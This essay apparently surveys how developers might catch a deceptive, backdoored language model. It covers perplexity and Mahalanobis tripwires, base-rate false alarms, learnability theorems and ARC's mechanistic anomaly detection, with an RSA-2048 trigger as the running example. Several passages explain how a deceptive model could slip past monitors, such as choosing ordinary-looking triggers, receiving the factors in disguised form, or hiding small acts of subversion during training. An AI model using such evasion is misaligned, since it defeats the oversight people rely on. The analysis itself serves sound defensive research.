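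Clymer answered that every imperfect detector has this problem, and that developers could reduce it by holding some detectors out of training and consulting them only at the end. If one of these detected deception, the developers would start again with a different approach, which they would choose because it seemed likely to discourage deception rather than to fool the detector. He thought it important that people, not the learning algorithm, would search for the new approach.

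A small calculation shows why the new approach matters. Let q be the chance that a training run produces a deceptive model and m the share of deceptive models that the held-out detector misses, and ignore false alarms. If the developers repeat training until a model passes, the chance that this model is deceptive is

qm ÷ (qm + 1 − q).

With q at 50 per cent and m at 10 per cent, that is about 9 per cent. With q at 99 per cent, it is about 91 per cent, even though the detector is just as good. Repeating the same kind of run doesn't improve either figure. To improve them, the developers have to lower q without raising m.

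The same worry applies to an input tripwire if training can influence its score. A Mahalanobis detector computes its score from the activations of the model it guards. If developers penalise that model for false alarms, it may learn to represent all unfamiliar inputs, including the trigger, as ordinary ones. Training the guarded model does not affect perplexity computed by a separate model with fixed parameters, but a deceptive model that knows about the tripwire could still evade it by settling on a trigger that looks more ordinary than a 309-digit number.

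Clymer did not think the trojans of 2022 were a good stand-in for deception, since researchers could find their triggers too easily by brute-force search. He expected a better test from agents that take many actions in sequence, where triggers can be long and complicated. He saw much of the existing work as groundwork for that test.

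## The case that such a detector would flag nearly everything

A tripwire has to flag the trigger and let ordinary prompts through, and the operator has only one threshold to set. The objection is that no threshold will do both. Because of drift, a detector sensitive enough to flag the trigger may also flag most harmless prompts, perhaps nearly all of them. Operators would then have to switch it off or ignore it.

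### How the trigger sets the false-positive rate

Write s(x) for the anomaly score of a prompt x, and let t be a prompt that contains the trigger. To catch t, the operator has to set the threshold no higher than s(t), so the smallest possible false-positive rate is

F(t) = the share of harmless deployment prompts x with s(x) ≥ s(t).

The training data affects only the score each prompt gets. The trigger's score is then compared with the scores of the other prompts that arrive in deployment, so a trigger can be stranger than anything in the training data and still score lower than most of the harmless prompts.

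An average over many triggers can hide this. Ignoring ties, a detector's AUROC is 1 minus the average of F(t) over the dangerous inputs in the test set, so an AUROC of 0.96 means that F(t) averages 4 per cent. A set of 100 triggers could produce that average if 96 scored above every harmless prompt and four scored below every harmless prompt. A deceptive model may have only one trigger, and nobody knows in advance which kind it is.

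If deployment prompts were independent draws from the same distribution as the training data, developers could at least control the false alarms. They would score n harmless prompts and set the threshold just above the highest score. The next harmless prompt is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it has the highest score, and can cause a false alarm, with probability 1 ÷ (n + 1). With n at one million, that is about one false alarm per million harmless prompts. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a bound of this size in an interview with Filan (2023) for the podcast AXRP.

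Xu had in mind a detector that examines a model's reasoning instead of its inputs, but his bound needs the same assumption, and drift violates it in the same way. In his hypothetical example, the current date is always before 2023 during a model's training, and the model is then used in 2024. A detector that treats every change in a former constant as an anomaly would flag the date itself.

### An example with 4,096 dimensions

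The size of the problem depends on how the score combines its measurements. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of any real model. A detector uses the squared Mahalanobis distance on a layer with 4,096 activations. In the training data, each activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, follows a normal distribution and varies independently of the others. The squared distance is then a plain sum:

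D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₄₀₉₆².

For training inputs, the sum has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.5. It adds so many independent terms that its distribution is close to normal, and the percentages for D² below use that approximation. The operator sets the threshold three standard deviations above the mean, at about 4,368, so the detector flags about 0.13 per cent of training inputs, or one in 740.

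After release the inputs drift, and the mean of every activation moves by 0.3 standard deviations. This shift is hard to notice in any single activation, because the old and new distributions overlap by 88 per cent. But it adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the expected sum for each activation, and about 369 across all of them. The average drifted input scores about 4,465, above the threshold. The detector flags about 84 per cent of drifted inputs, all of them harmless.

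A trigger then appears in an otherwise familiar prompt, moving one activation by 5 standard deviations and leaving the others unchanged. A single activation deviates that far by chance less than once in a million inputs, but the shift adds only 25 to the expected sum, or 0.28 of the sum's standard deviation. To catch even half of such prompts, the operator has to lower the threshold to their average score, about 4,121. The detector then flags about 39 per cent of training inputs and over 99.9 per cent of drifted ones.

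| Threshold on D² | Training inputs flagged | Drifted inputs flagged | Trigger prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,526 | 0.0001% | 27% | 0.0004% |
| 4,368 | 0.13% | 84% | 0.3% |
| 4,121 | 39% | over 99.9% | 50% |

The threshold in the first row flags one training input in a million. Even at that threshold, the detector flags about a quarter of the drifted inputs, and it almost never catches the trigger.

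The number of activations, d, explains the pattern. If drift moves every activation by δ standard deviations, the average score rises by δ²√(d/2) standard deviations of the sum. If a trigger moves a single activation by k standard deviations, the average score rises by k²/√(2d) standard deviations of the sum. Adding activations therefore increases the drift's effect on the score and reduces the trigger's. With only 16 activations, the same drift would add 0.25 standard deviations and the same trigger 4.4. With 4,096, a trigger would have to move its activation by 0.3 × 64 = 19.2 standard deviations to add as much as the drift does.

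A trigger is easier to flag in a drifted prompt, but this doesn't help the operator much. At the threshold of 4,368, the detector flags about 90 per cent of drifted prompts that contain the trigger and 84 per cent of those that don't, so an alarm on a drifted prompt is hardly any evidence of a trigger.

The 84 per cent figure is sensitive to the assumptions. If the drift is 0.1 standard deviations instead of 0.3, the detector flags only about 0.6 per cent of drifted inputs at the same threshold. If the drift stays at 0.3 but affects only a tenth of the activations, it flags about 0.5 per cent. Activations in a real network are also correlated, and some take extreme values far more often than a normal distribution would predict. The 39 per cent figure is less sensitive because it involves no drift. It comes from adding one unusual measurement to 4,095 ordinary ones.

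### Triggers that resemble ordinary inputs

A better score would dilute the trigger less. But even a very good measure of unfamiliarity can't distinguish some triggers from harmless prompts that are unfamiliar in the same way.

A measure such as perplexity can't distinguish the factors of RSA-2048 from other random numbers of the same length, and harmless prompts sometimes contain such numbers. A program that generates a 2,048-bit RSA key chooses two random primes of about 1,024 bits each, and a programmer debugging it might paste those primes into a prompt and ask why a test fails. Unless the score involves multiplying or dividing the numbers, the detector will flag both this prompt and the RSA-2048 trigger, or neither.

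Such a detector would flag few harmless prompts. Those at risk contain long random-looking strings, such as encryption keys, file hashes and compressed data. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a string like that, the false-positive rate is about 0.1 per cent, which may still be too high for a busy service.

News is a harder case. Suppose a deceptive model's trigger is a report of events that no tester could have invented in full detail, which is the more practical version of the RSA-2048 trigger. A prompt containing such a report is unfamiliar because the events are recent, but harmless prompts about recent events are unfamiliar for the same reason. Making the detector better at recognising new events therefore raises the scores of both. If 20 per cent of harmless prompts mention something that happened after the training cutoff, and the trigger's score is typical of that group, the detector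 has to flag about half the group, or 10 per cent of all harmless prompts, to catch the trigger. The group also grows as the model stays in use.

Filan pressed Xu on the case of an AI journalist that meets a story unlike any in its first million samples, such as a coup attempt in Russia that had recently ended after a day. The journalist can't do its job if the monitor flags the story and stops the model from responding, but a monitor that lets the story through also lets through a model that was waiting for such an event. Xu answered that it would depend on whether the model was still reporting by the same kind of reasoning as before. A score computed from the story's text alone can't determine that, since the text is the same in both cases.

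Filan also mentioned Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Its users insisted that the year was 2023, which no user had done in its training data, and conversations turned into arguments. He thought such a change could affect many parts of a model's behaviour. The change of year is harmless drift, but it is also one of the first cues that a deceptive model might use.

### When almost every alarm is false

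Suppose engineers overcome all this and build a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of one in a million. A very popular model might receive a billion inputs a day, or 3.65 × 10^11 a year. If one input in a year contains a real trigger, the detector produces about 365,000 false alarms and one true one. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 365 billion.

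People tend to overlook this effect when they judge a test by its accuracy, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works out the effect's consequences for programs that look for intruders in a computer network.

Axelsson assumed a small installation whose logs record 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only about two-thirds of its alarms are true at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, the operator gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so at most about 2 per cent of alarms are true. Recall has much less effect. If it falls to 70 per cent while the false-positive rate stays at one in 100,000, about 58 per cent of alarms are still true.

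Axelsson thought operators would not tolerate a detector if much less than two-thirds of its alarms were real. He had found no experiments on intrusion alarms, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most operators will have lost faith in a detector by the time half its alarms are false. In the published results he compared, detectors that looked for unusual activity had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than his requirement. Some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to meeting it.

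Those results are old and concern computer networks, not language models, but the arithmetic still applies, and so does a warning about how researchers test detectors. Axelsson discussed an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA in which detectors were tested on new attacks. Their recall fell sharply, but their false-positive rates did not rise. He suspected this was because the evaluators had changed the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless background traffic. Such a benchmark measures how well a detector handles new dangers but leaves out drift, which is the main source of false alarms in the objection.

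A detector would flag nearly everything because its false-positive rate is high, not because true cases are rare. At one false alarm in a million, a billion daily inputs would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. A large company could pay for that, but the reviewers would together see only one true alarm a year and would have to distinguish it from about 365,000 false ones. With the 84 per cent false-positive rate from the example above, the same service would produce 840 million alarms a day, too many to review.

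### Recalibrating the detector

One reply is that the operator can keep adding recent prompts to the detector's reference data. In the 4,096-dimension example, this fully corrects for the drift. Once the operator recomputes the means, the threshold of three standard deviations again flags 0.13 per cent of harmless inputs.

Recalibration does not fix dilution, though. At that threshold the detector still flags only about 0.3 per cent of trigger prompts, and a threshold that catches half of them still flags 39 per cent of harmless inputs. The AUROC after recalibration is about 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

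The other weakness is that reference data always describes the past, so the next surprising event will look unfamiliar until the operator adds it. If that event is a deceptive model's trigger, the model may encounter it in the same hour as everyone else. Axelsson also noted that an attacker can gradually train a self-learning intrusion detector to accept his activity as normal. An operator who recalibrates automatically runs the same risk, while one who first checks that every new prompt is harmless has to do the work the detector was supposed to save.

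### Looking in the right place

A second reply is that the example used a bad detector. The operator could check only the activation that the trigger moves, instead of adding up 4,096 measurements. A detector that flags an input only when this activation is at least 5 standard deviations from its mean catches the trigger half the time. It flags about six in ten million training inputs and 14 in ten million drifted inputs. To set it up, however, the operator has to know which of the 4,096 activations the trigger will move.

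A less demanding version checks each measurement separately and raises an alarm if any one is extreme. With the cut-off again at 5 standard deviations, this detector catches about half of the trigger prompts and flags about 0.23 per cent of training inputs and 0.56 per cent of drifted ones. To catch the same share of trigger prompts, a detector that sums the measurements has to flag 39 per cent of training inputs and over 99.9 per cent of drifted ones. So the worst figures in the example come from summing the measurements, and checking them separately avoids those figures without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

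The improvement is easily lost. If the operator lowers the cut-off to 4 standard deviations to catch more triggers, the trigger's activation exceeds it 84 per cent of the time. But there are also 4,096 chances for something else to exceed it, so the detector now flags about 23 per cent of training inputs and 38 per cent of drifted ones. The calculation also relies on activations being normally distributed, and more frequent extreme values would set off many more alarms.

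The assumption that the trigger affects a single activation matters even more. If the trigger spreads the same total effect evenly over all 4,096 activations, each moves by only 5 ÷ 64, or about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too little for separate checks to detect. The trigger would again stand out by 5 standard deviations if the operator measured the activations along that combined direction, but there are infinitely many directions to choose from. Checking each activation separately is a guess about the trigger's form, which may be reasonable, but nobody can confirm it without an example of the trigger.

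### Testing for the puzzle exactly

A program can detect the factors of RSA-2048 without an anomaly score by testing whether any long number in a prompt divides RSA-2048. Once the program excludes trivial cases such as 1 and RSA-2048 itself, only the two factors pass, so the false-positive rate is practically zero. Developers could add the other unfactored challenge numbers, which would take one more division each, and also test for an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeroes.

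This helps only if the developers have guessed the puzzle. The model could instead be waiting for the factors of any other hard number in its training data, including the public key of some website. Even with the right puzzle, the solution may arrive in a form that the program does not test. A prompt could give the factors in binary or split one of them between two messages. It could also give only the sum of the factors. If p and q are the factors of N and S is their sum, then p and q are the two solutions of

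x² − Sx + N = 0,

and a model with access to a calculator could recover them at once. The sum does not divide RSA-2048, so a simple divisibility test would miss it.

Axelsson's field has the same division of labour. Signature detection looks for known attacks and produces few false alarms. Anomaly detection looks for anything unusual, so it can find new attacks but has far more trouble with false alarms. All the systems in the DARPA evaluation used signatures, and their recall fell on unfamiliar attacks. Axelsson noted early suggestions to combine the two methods, and the operator of a language model could combine them too. The exact tests would cover the famous puzzles, and the anomaly detector would look for triggers that nobody has thought of.

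### What theorists have proved

All of these examples concern particular scores, and a cleverer detector might do better. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any algorithm could succeed. They call the distribution that produces the training data in-distribution (ID). At test time, inputs come from a mixture of this distribution and a second, OOD distribution, from which the algorithm has seen no examples. The error of a detection rule h is

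R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h),

where α is the share of OOD inputs. In the simplest case, R_in is the false-positive rate on ID inputs, and R_out is the share of OOD inputs that the rule misses.

OOD detection is *learnable* for a given collection of ID and OOD pairs if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as its training sample grows. The expected difference between the two errors must be at most ε(n) after n training examples, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows and is the same for every pair in the collection.

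Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this for all possible pairs, except in the trivial case where all the available rules flag the same inputs. The difficulty is overlap, meaning inputs that either distribution could produce. For such an input, the better decision depends on how common OOD inputs are and how likely each distribution is to produce it, and a training sample with no OOD inputs contains no information about either. The news trigger is similar, since the same headline may come from an ordinary user or be the event that triggers the model.

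Fang and colleagues showed that, for detectors built from standard fully connected networks or from scores such as the maximum softmax probability, even non-overlapping distributions are learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If the network is large enough, this condition is also sufficient. Text of limited length meets it in principle, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^4,699 forms, and in the worst case the number of training examples needed grows with the number of possible inputs.

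Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened this negative result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They let the algorithm choose any rule and determine when to stop collecting examples. It still fails if the only assumption is that the two distributions do not overlap, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many ID distributions.

A maximally cautious procedure accepts an input only if no pair of distributions consistent with the training sample could make that input OOD. It never misses an OOD input. But if the only assumption is that the distributions don't overlap, any input that isn't an exact copy of a training example might be OOD, so the procedure flags all of them.

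The outlook improves if there is a gap, meaning that every OOD input lies farther than some known distance τ from every ID input. The cautious procedure can then accept anything within τ of a training example, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill up the ID region. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that this works, and that if the ID region also has a limited size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Smooth probability distributions allow similar results without a gap. Fang and colleagues had already found that OOD detection is learnable, under suitable conditions, when the OOD inputs clearly differ from the ID inputs in both content and style, as when a system trained on handwritten digits is given photographs of landscapes. They warned that it may not be learnable when the two kinds of input are similar, and that no single algorithm should be expected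 to work everywhere. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory to the measures researchers commonly use to compare detectors, and again found both impossible cases and workable ones.

These theorems give the objection only limited support, because an impossibility result for a whole collection of distributions does not prove that a given detector fails on a given trigger. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because real data has helpful properties that the worst case lacks. The positive results are also of limited use to an operator, because the theory counts flagging any input from outside the training distribution as correct, even if the input is harmless drift. A perfect detector would therefore flag the new programming library and the election report along with the trigger. An operator needs a gap between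 the trigger and all harmless deployment inputs, including drifted ones, and a gap between the trigger and the training data does not guarantee that.

### When "nearly everything" overstates the problem

A detector that catches the trigger will flag nearly everything if most harmless inputs have drifted and score higher than the trigger. This can happen when the score adds up thousands of measurements, drift slightly shifts most of them, and the trigger changes only a few. A detector can also flag nearly everything if it has to catch every conceivable trigger without assuming anything about what triggers look like.

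The claim that such a detector would flag nearly everything is too strong for the original RSA-2048 trigger. A detector that scores short stretches of text would flag two 309-digit numbers, and most prompts contain nothing like them. If the trigger were made of recent events, the detector would falsely flag roughly those prompts that are at least as new, which may be 10 per cent of all prompts soon after release and much more some years later. Developers could reduce these false alarms if they knew something about the trigger, but the thought experiment assumes that they don't.

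The weaker claim that nearly every alarm would be false holds in almost every case. It applies to any detector whose false-positive rate is well above the frequency of real triggers, and if a trigger arrives once a year, no known detector is likely to have a low enough rate. How much this matters depends on what follows an alarm. A rate of 1,000 alarms a day is intolerable if each one shuts down a service, but the company may hardly notice them if each one sends the prompt to a weaker model or to an automatic test on an isolated copy.

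Most of these false alarms would be for unusual inputs that the model handles normally. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or finding out what a model knows) distinguishes unusual inputs from unusual model behavior. A model may behave normally on an outlier, and it may behave abnormally on an input that looks ordinary. Even an input detector that raised no false alarms on drift would miss abnormal behavior on ordinary-looking inputs.

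## The case for monitoring the model's reasons instead of its inputs

A monitor could check only how the model arrived at its output, however strange the input is. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed this idea at ARC under the name *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Developers take a set of inputs on which they trust the model's behaviour and look for an explanation of why the model behaves well on them. After release, the monitor flags any output that this explanation does not cover. If the model uses its usual reasoning on an unfamiliar prompt, the monitor should not raise an alarm.

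### The diamond and the cameras

In a November 2022 post for ARC, Christiano gives the example of a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner could use these predictions to rule out any security plan after which the diamond no longer appears on camera. But the diamond would still seem to be there if a robber swapped it for a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted images are the same in each case, so the owner has to find out why the model predicts them.

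The owner starts with a trusted set of situations without tampering. In these situations, the model predicts a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels barely change and the views from several cameras agree. Something in the model's computation must produce that pattern. Perhaps the model represents a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light into the cameras, in which case that is the normal reason for the pattern.

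Now the model predicts the result of a plan under which a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same although the arrangement of atoms changes, so the normal reason for an unchanged picture does not apply. Christiano argues that even an atom-perfect copy would count as an anomaly. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them. Here the robber caused a huge disturbance and engineered it to leave the same arrangement behind.

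The explanation has to refer to the model's parameters and inputs. "The developers trained it to match reality" is not enough, because it is equally true when the model predicts a picture of a fake. But nobody has to understand the explanation. The monitor only needs to identify which computations matter on the trusted set, not what each represents. This could make the task easier than interpretability, where researchers try to describe a model's internal computations in terms people understand.

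The number f(x) measures some property of the model's output on input x, such as how clearly a diamond appears. On the trusted set, f(x) varies around its mean, E[f]. For a new input x\*, the monitor estimates how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the trusted set.

### How much the explanation may leave out

An explanation of a real model would combine many mechanisms, and a few of them could be bad. The model may give tampering a small probability even if no trusted example involves it. Christiano's post for ARC therefore proposes a cautious rule in which developers choose a number ε larger than the share of the trusted behaviour that bad mechanisms could account for. They then consider every part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of that behaviour. The monitor flags a new output if any of these parts fails to explain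 it.

In a hypothetical example, the diamond appears safe for one of three separate reasons. The model predicts no theft in 90 per cent of trusted cases, a guard stopping the thief in 9.99 per cent, and tampering in 0.01 per cent. If ε is 0.1 per cent, the monitor can leave out tampering because the other two reasons account for 99.99 per cent of the cases, so it flags any output that depends on tampering. It can't leave out the guard without losing 9.99 per cent of the cases, so it accepts outputs that depend on the guard.

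The rule works without a list of bad reasons, but it also flags harmless reasons if they are rare. When the reasons are separate, as here, it flags every reason that accounts for a share of ε or less of the trusted cases. If 200 harmless reasons each account for 0.05 per cent of those cases, the monitor flags 10 per cent of inputs before any drift occurs. Christiano describes an extreme case with a billion equally common reasons and ε at one in a billion, where the monitor can't distinguish any of them from tampering. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable, because a carefully prepared trusted set allows a smaller ε.

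### The RSA-2048 model, step by step

The behaviour to explain is the RSA-2048 model's helpful answers to prompts. The developers collect, say, a million prompts and check that the answers are good. A complete explanation must include the fact that the model's built-in divisibility test for the factors came out negative on every prompt.

Xu made the same argument about a simpler model in his interview with Filan. The model checks each day whether day 50 has arrived, and plans to attack when it has. Training covers only the first 40 days, while deployment lasts until day 60. Any explanation of why the model was harmless in training depends on the check always giving the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds, and the monitor can raise an alarm even if nobody knows what the model will do next.

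The table compares an ideal monitor of this kind with two detectors that examine only the prompt.

| Prompt | Perplexity detector | Divisibility test on the text | Ideal monitor of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that uses last month's library | Possible alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two random primes from a new RSA key | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| The factors of RSA-2048 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
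| Only the sum of the factors | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm, if the model recovers the factors |

Unlike the perplexity detector, the model can distinguish the factors from other random primes. Its behaviour depends on that distinction, so the monitor can use the model's own test. This also works for the last row, because the model can defect on the factors, in whatever form they arrive, only if something in its computation detects them. The developers also don't have to guess which puzzle the model has chosen.

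The ideal monitor would raise no alarm for the harmless encryption keys and file hashes that set off a perplexity detector. It could avoid even more false alarms when the triggers are made of recent news, since a model may summarise a new event the same way it summarises old ones. Xu compared this to arithmetic when he spoke to Filan. He would not want an alarm when a model adds larger numbers than it saw in training, if it uses the same algorithm it learned there.

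In his post for ARC, Christiano proposed testing such monitors on planted backdoors. He made the test hard by requiring the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor.

### New situations that call for new reasons

These gains depend on the model's reasons staying the same when its inputs drift, and in the vault they may change. The trusted situations may not include any attempt to steal the diamond. If a thief later comes and the model stops the theft with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred before. The monitor then flags the defence just as it would flag tampering. Christiano considered this a much more severe source of false alarms than rare reasons within the trusted set.

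Vaniver, a commenter on the ARC post, thought that most important cases would be like this. For example, nobody can check whether a new cancer drug works for the normal reason if no drug has ever cured that cancer. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, and that how the patient became healthy doesn't matter.

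To make this distinction precise, Christiano suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Xu gave Filan an example in which a diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor reports one half of the time. Both sensors report a diamond in 50 per cent of cases, rather than the 25 per cent expected if they were independent, because the diamond causes both reports.

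On a new input, the monitor looks for a part of the explanation that accounts for about 99.9 per cent of the trusted behaviour and for each sensor's report separately, but not for both reports together. If a wall has stopped the thief, no such part exists, because any account of either report has to include the wall and the diamond behind it, and explaining the trusted cases already requires the link from a diamond to both reports. If a plan fakes each report separately, such a part does exist, because two simultaneous faults were so rare in the trusted cases that the explanation can omit them.

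In Xu's illustration, each plan is a set of levers to flip, and each lever costs $1. Three levers together build the wall, a fourth fakes one sensor, and a fifth fakes the other. A search for the cheapest plan that satisfies both sensors would return the one that fakes them for $2 instead of the one that builds the wall for $3. The two-sensor test rules out the $2 plan and accepts the wall, although both plans are new.

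The two sensors are less clear for a chatbot waiting for the factors of RSA-2048. For deceptive models, Christiano thought it might be acceptable to flag every new situation and have people examine it. Xu described such a procedure to Filan, in which developers put every mechanism from training on an approved list, inspect any other mechanism that appears, and add it to the list if it is harmless. He thought this could work in a world that doesn't change too fast, with a model that rarely needs to act in ways people don't understand.

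This procedure resembles recalibrating an input detector, except that the developers approve mechanisms instead of inputs. It should need fewer updates, since one mechanism can handle many topics. The size of the reduction depends on how often a real model uses a new mechanism for a new topic, which the theory does not specify.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, still expected many false alarms. He explained his doubts in a series of posts that begins with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). In one example, a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots and the model defends the diamond with its own swarm. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define the usual reason broadly enough to include this defence and still exclude tampering. He suspected that an unfamiliar type of drill might set off the monitor, while others at ARC thought it would take something more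 outlandish. He also doubted that this disagreement was well defined, since nobody had an algorithm to argue about.

Matolcsi knew a slightly different form of the two-sensor idea, in which the monitor deletes some of the model's planned actions and checks whether the predicted sensor readings still agree. Deleting half of a tampering plan leaves one sensor faked and the other working, so the readings disagree. An honest defence cut in half may lose the diamond, but every sensor then shows that it is gone. Matolcsi found this clever, but he pointed out that an honest plan can fail the test. If a robber attacks the cameras and the model defends them, deleting half of the defence leaves some cameras in the robber's control, and the readings disagree. A dishonest plan may also pass if it consists of hiring other people to do the tampering, because half of a hiring plan is unlikely to produce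 mixed readings.

An ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* counted these false alarms among the most serious objections. The researcher still thought a general theory of explanations for neural networks would be useful for something, even if this application had to change.

### A model that was already deceptive

The monitor could also miss the trigger, because a deceptive model behaves well on the trusted set to serve its plan and later defects for the same reason. Filan raised this objection with Xu about the day-50 model. Matolcsi thought it left the developers with a dilemma. If they define the usual reason broadly, it may include "do whatever helps the plan", and if they define it narrowly, the false alarms return.

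Vikrant Varma raised the same problem in the comments on Christiano's ARC post. Christiano answered that the model considers on every input whether to tell the truth or to defect, and on the trusted set it always decides to tell the truth. Replacing this decision with the constant "tell the truth" leaves the behaviour on the trusted set unchanged, so a part of the explanation that contains only the constant accounts for that behaviour. That part fails to explain a later decision to lie, and under the cautious rule a single failure is enough for an alarm.

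In the RSA-2048 model, the substitution fixes the result of the divisibility test at "no", which leaves the answers to the trusted prompts unchanged. When a prompt contains the factors, the altered computation gives a helpful answer while the real model defects, and the monitor flags the difference. The absence of the factors correctly explains the model's good behaviour on the trusted prompts, but it does not account for what the model does when the factors are present.

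This answer causes false alarms, as Xu's example of the date shows. The same substitution fixes the year at its old value, so a harmless model's correct answer about the current year looks as anomalous as a lie. In both cases, something that used to be constant has changed and affected the output. The cautious rule uses no other information, so it can only catch the deceptive model by also flagging the harmless one.

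The substitution also fails if the model sometimes defected on the trusted set. Matolcsi mentions that a model might commit small, hidden acts of subversion during training, which would make defection part of the normal explanation. Xu had only a tentative idea of how developers could know that their trusted set was clean. He suggested to Filan that developers start with a randomly initialized network, which can't plan anything as coherent as faking every sensor. They could then check whether a later, more capable version keeps the diamond visible for the same reason.

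Ramana Kumar worried about a failure that involves no planning. The normal reason might rest on an odd concept inside the model that matches a stable diamond on the trusted set but also applies to a fake. In the comments on the ARC post, Christiano said he could not construct a concrete example and asked for one. Kumar objected that this made the proposal unfalsifiable. Christiano disagreed, because people could look for a model that clearly distinguishes two mechanisms even though no explanation separates them. Once they had a working algorithm, they could also try it on backdoors and cases of tampering.

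Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, wondered whether the monitor would be a second AI that needed a monitor of its own. Christiano answered that the monitor has to solve search problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Developers could then check a proposed explanation without trusting the program that found it.

### Comparison with a simpler copy

Developers could build a similar alarm without explaining anything. They would train a second model, m, to imitate the original model, M, on the trusted prompts (a method called distillation). Because m's training data would include neither the factors nor M's response to them, m would presumably answer them like any other long numbers. For each prompt x, the monitor would compute d(M(x), m(x)), a measure of how much the two models' answers differ. It would pass on M's answer if d is below a threshold and flag it otherwise.

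But developers who have m could let it answer every prompt. That costs less than running two models, and no prompt goes unanswered. Keeping M is worthwhile only if its answers are better, and its better answers are often the ones that differ from m's. If M improves on m for 20 per cent of prompts, a low threshold flags most of those prompts and wastes the advantage of having M, while a high threshold may miss a subtle defection.

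Monitoring M's reasons is meant to avoid this trade-off. The monitor could accept an answer far better than m's if M produced it by its usual mechanisms, and flag even a small difference from m's answer if it came from a new mechanism. But if new topics trigger new mechanisms about as often as they make M and m disagree, the developers gain nothing over distillation and would do better to use m alone.

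ARC often works on a simplified problem in which developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from what the slow model would have given, and the monitor has to detect this without running the slow model. Matolcsi was pessimistic about even this version. In chess, for example, the slow model could be an exhaustive search of every line of play, and the fast one could be a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but he could not imagine finding parts of the network that correspond to parts of the search.

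### Two mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Monitoring a model's reasons also requires an efficient way to tell which of two mechanisms produced an output. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano examines whether this is always possible. His hardest example comes from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is likely to be prime. It picks a random whole number a below n and divides aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and a second try with a different a exposes most of the composite numbers that passed the first time. But a few composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. There are seven below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, and the smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

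Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test for different reasons. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. A prime n passes as a direct result of this theorem. The Carmichael number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, and it passes because subtracting 1 from each of these primes gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So a^561 and a leave the same remainder on division by each of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561.

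Developers who knew only the Fermat test might use it as their definition of "prime", since nearly every random number that passes is prime. If they had an AI search for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes but common among composites, it might well return a Carmichael number, which is a composite that passes the test. Similarly, a search for plans that result in the cameras showing happy people might return a plan that fakes the pictures. If no efficient program can distinguish the fake from the real case, a monitor can't flag it. Christiano finds this prospect extremely weird, since the model would in some sense not know whether the people were real.

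Better tests exist for numbers. If n is prime, the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. The Rabin–Miller test looks for an exception. When n = 561, 2^280 leaves remainder 1 and 2^140 leaves remainder 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is an exception, so 561 is not prime.

Christiano knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that an efficient test could not tell apart. But he did not think this proved much, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found stronger primality tests in the 1970s, and a learning algorithm might likewise find the Fermat test without finding the stronger ones. He gave a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of the principle is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

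If the principle fails, interpretability has the same problem, because understanding the model doesn't help when no efficient test exists. Christiano's fallbacks in the ARC post include sensors so hard to fool that doing the intended task is easier, and methods that work only while the model "knows what's going on".

The RSA-2048 model is an easier case. It defects only when a division leaves no remainder, so the remainder separates its two mechanisms exactly. Finding that division among billions of parameters is hard. In the comments on his 2022 ARC post, Christiano describes a deliberately scrambled program for which a simple separating test exists but is hard to find. An ARC researcher accepts in a 2026 overview that strong enough scrambling would defeat any analysis of a finished model. ARC's answer is to watch the model during training and record each new structure as it forms.

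### ARC's programme in 2026

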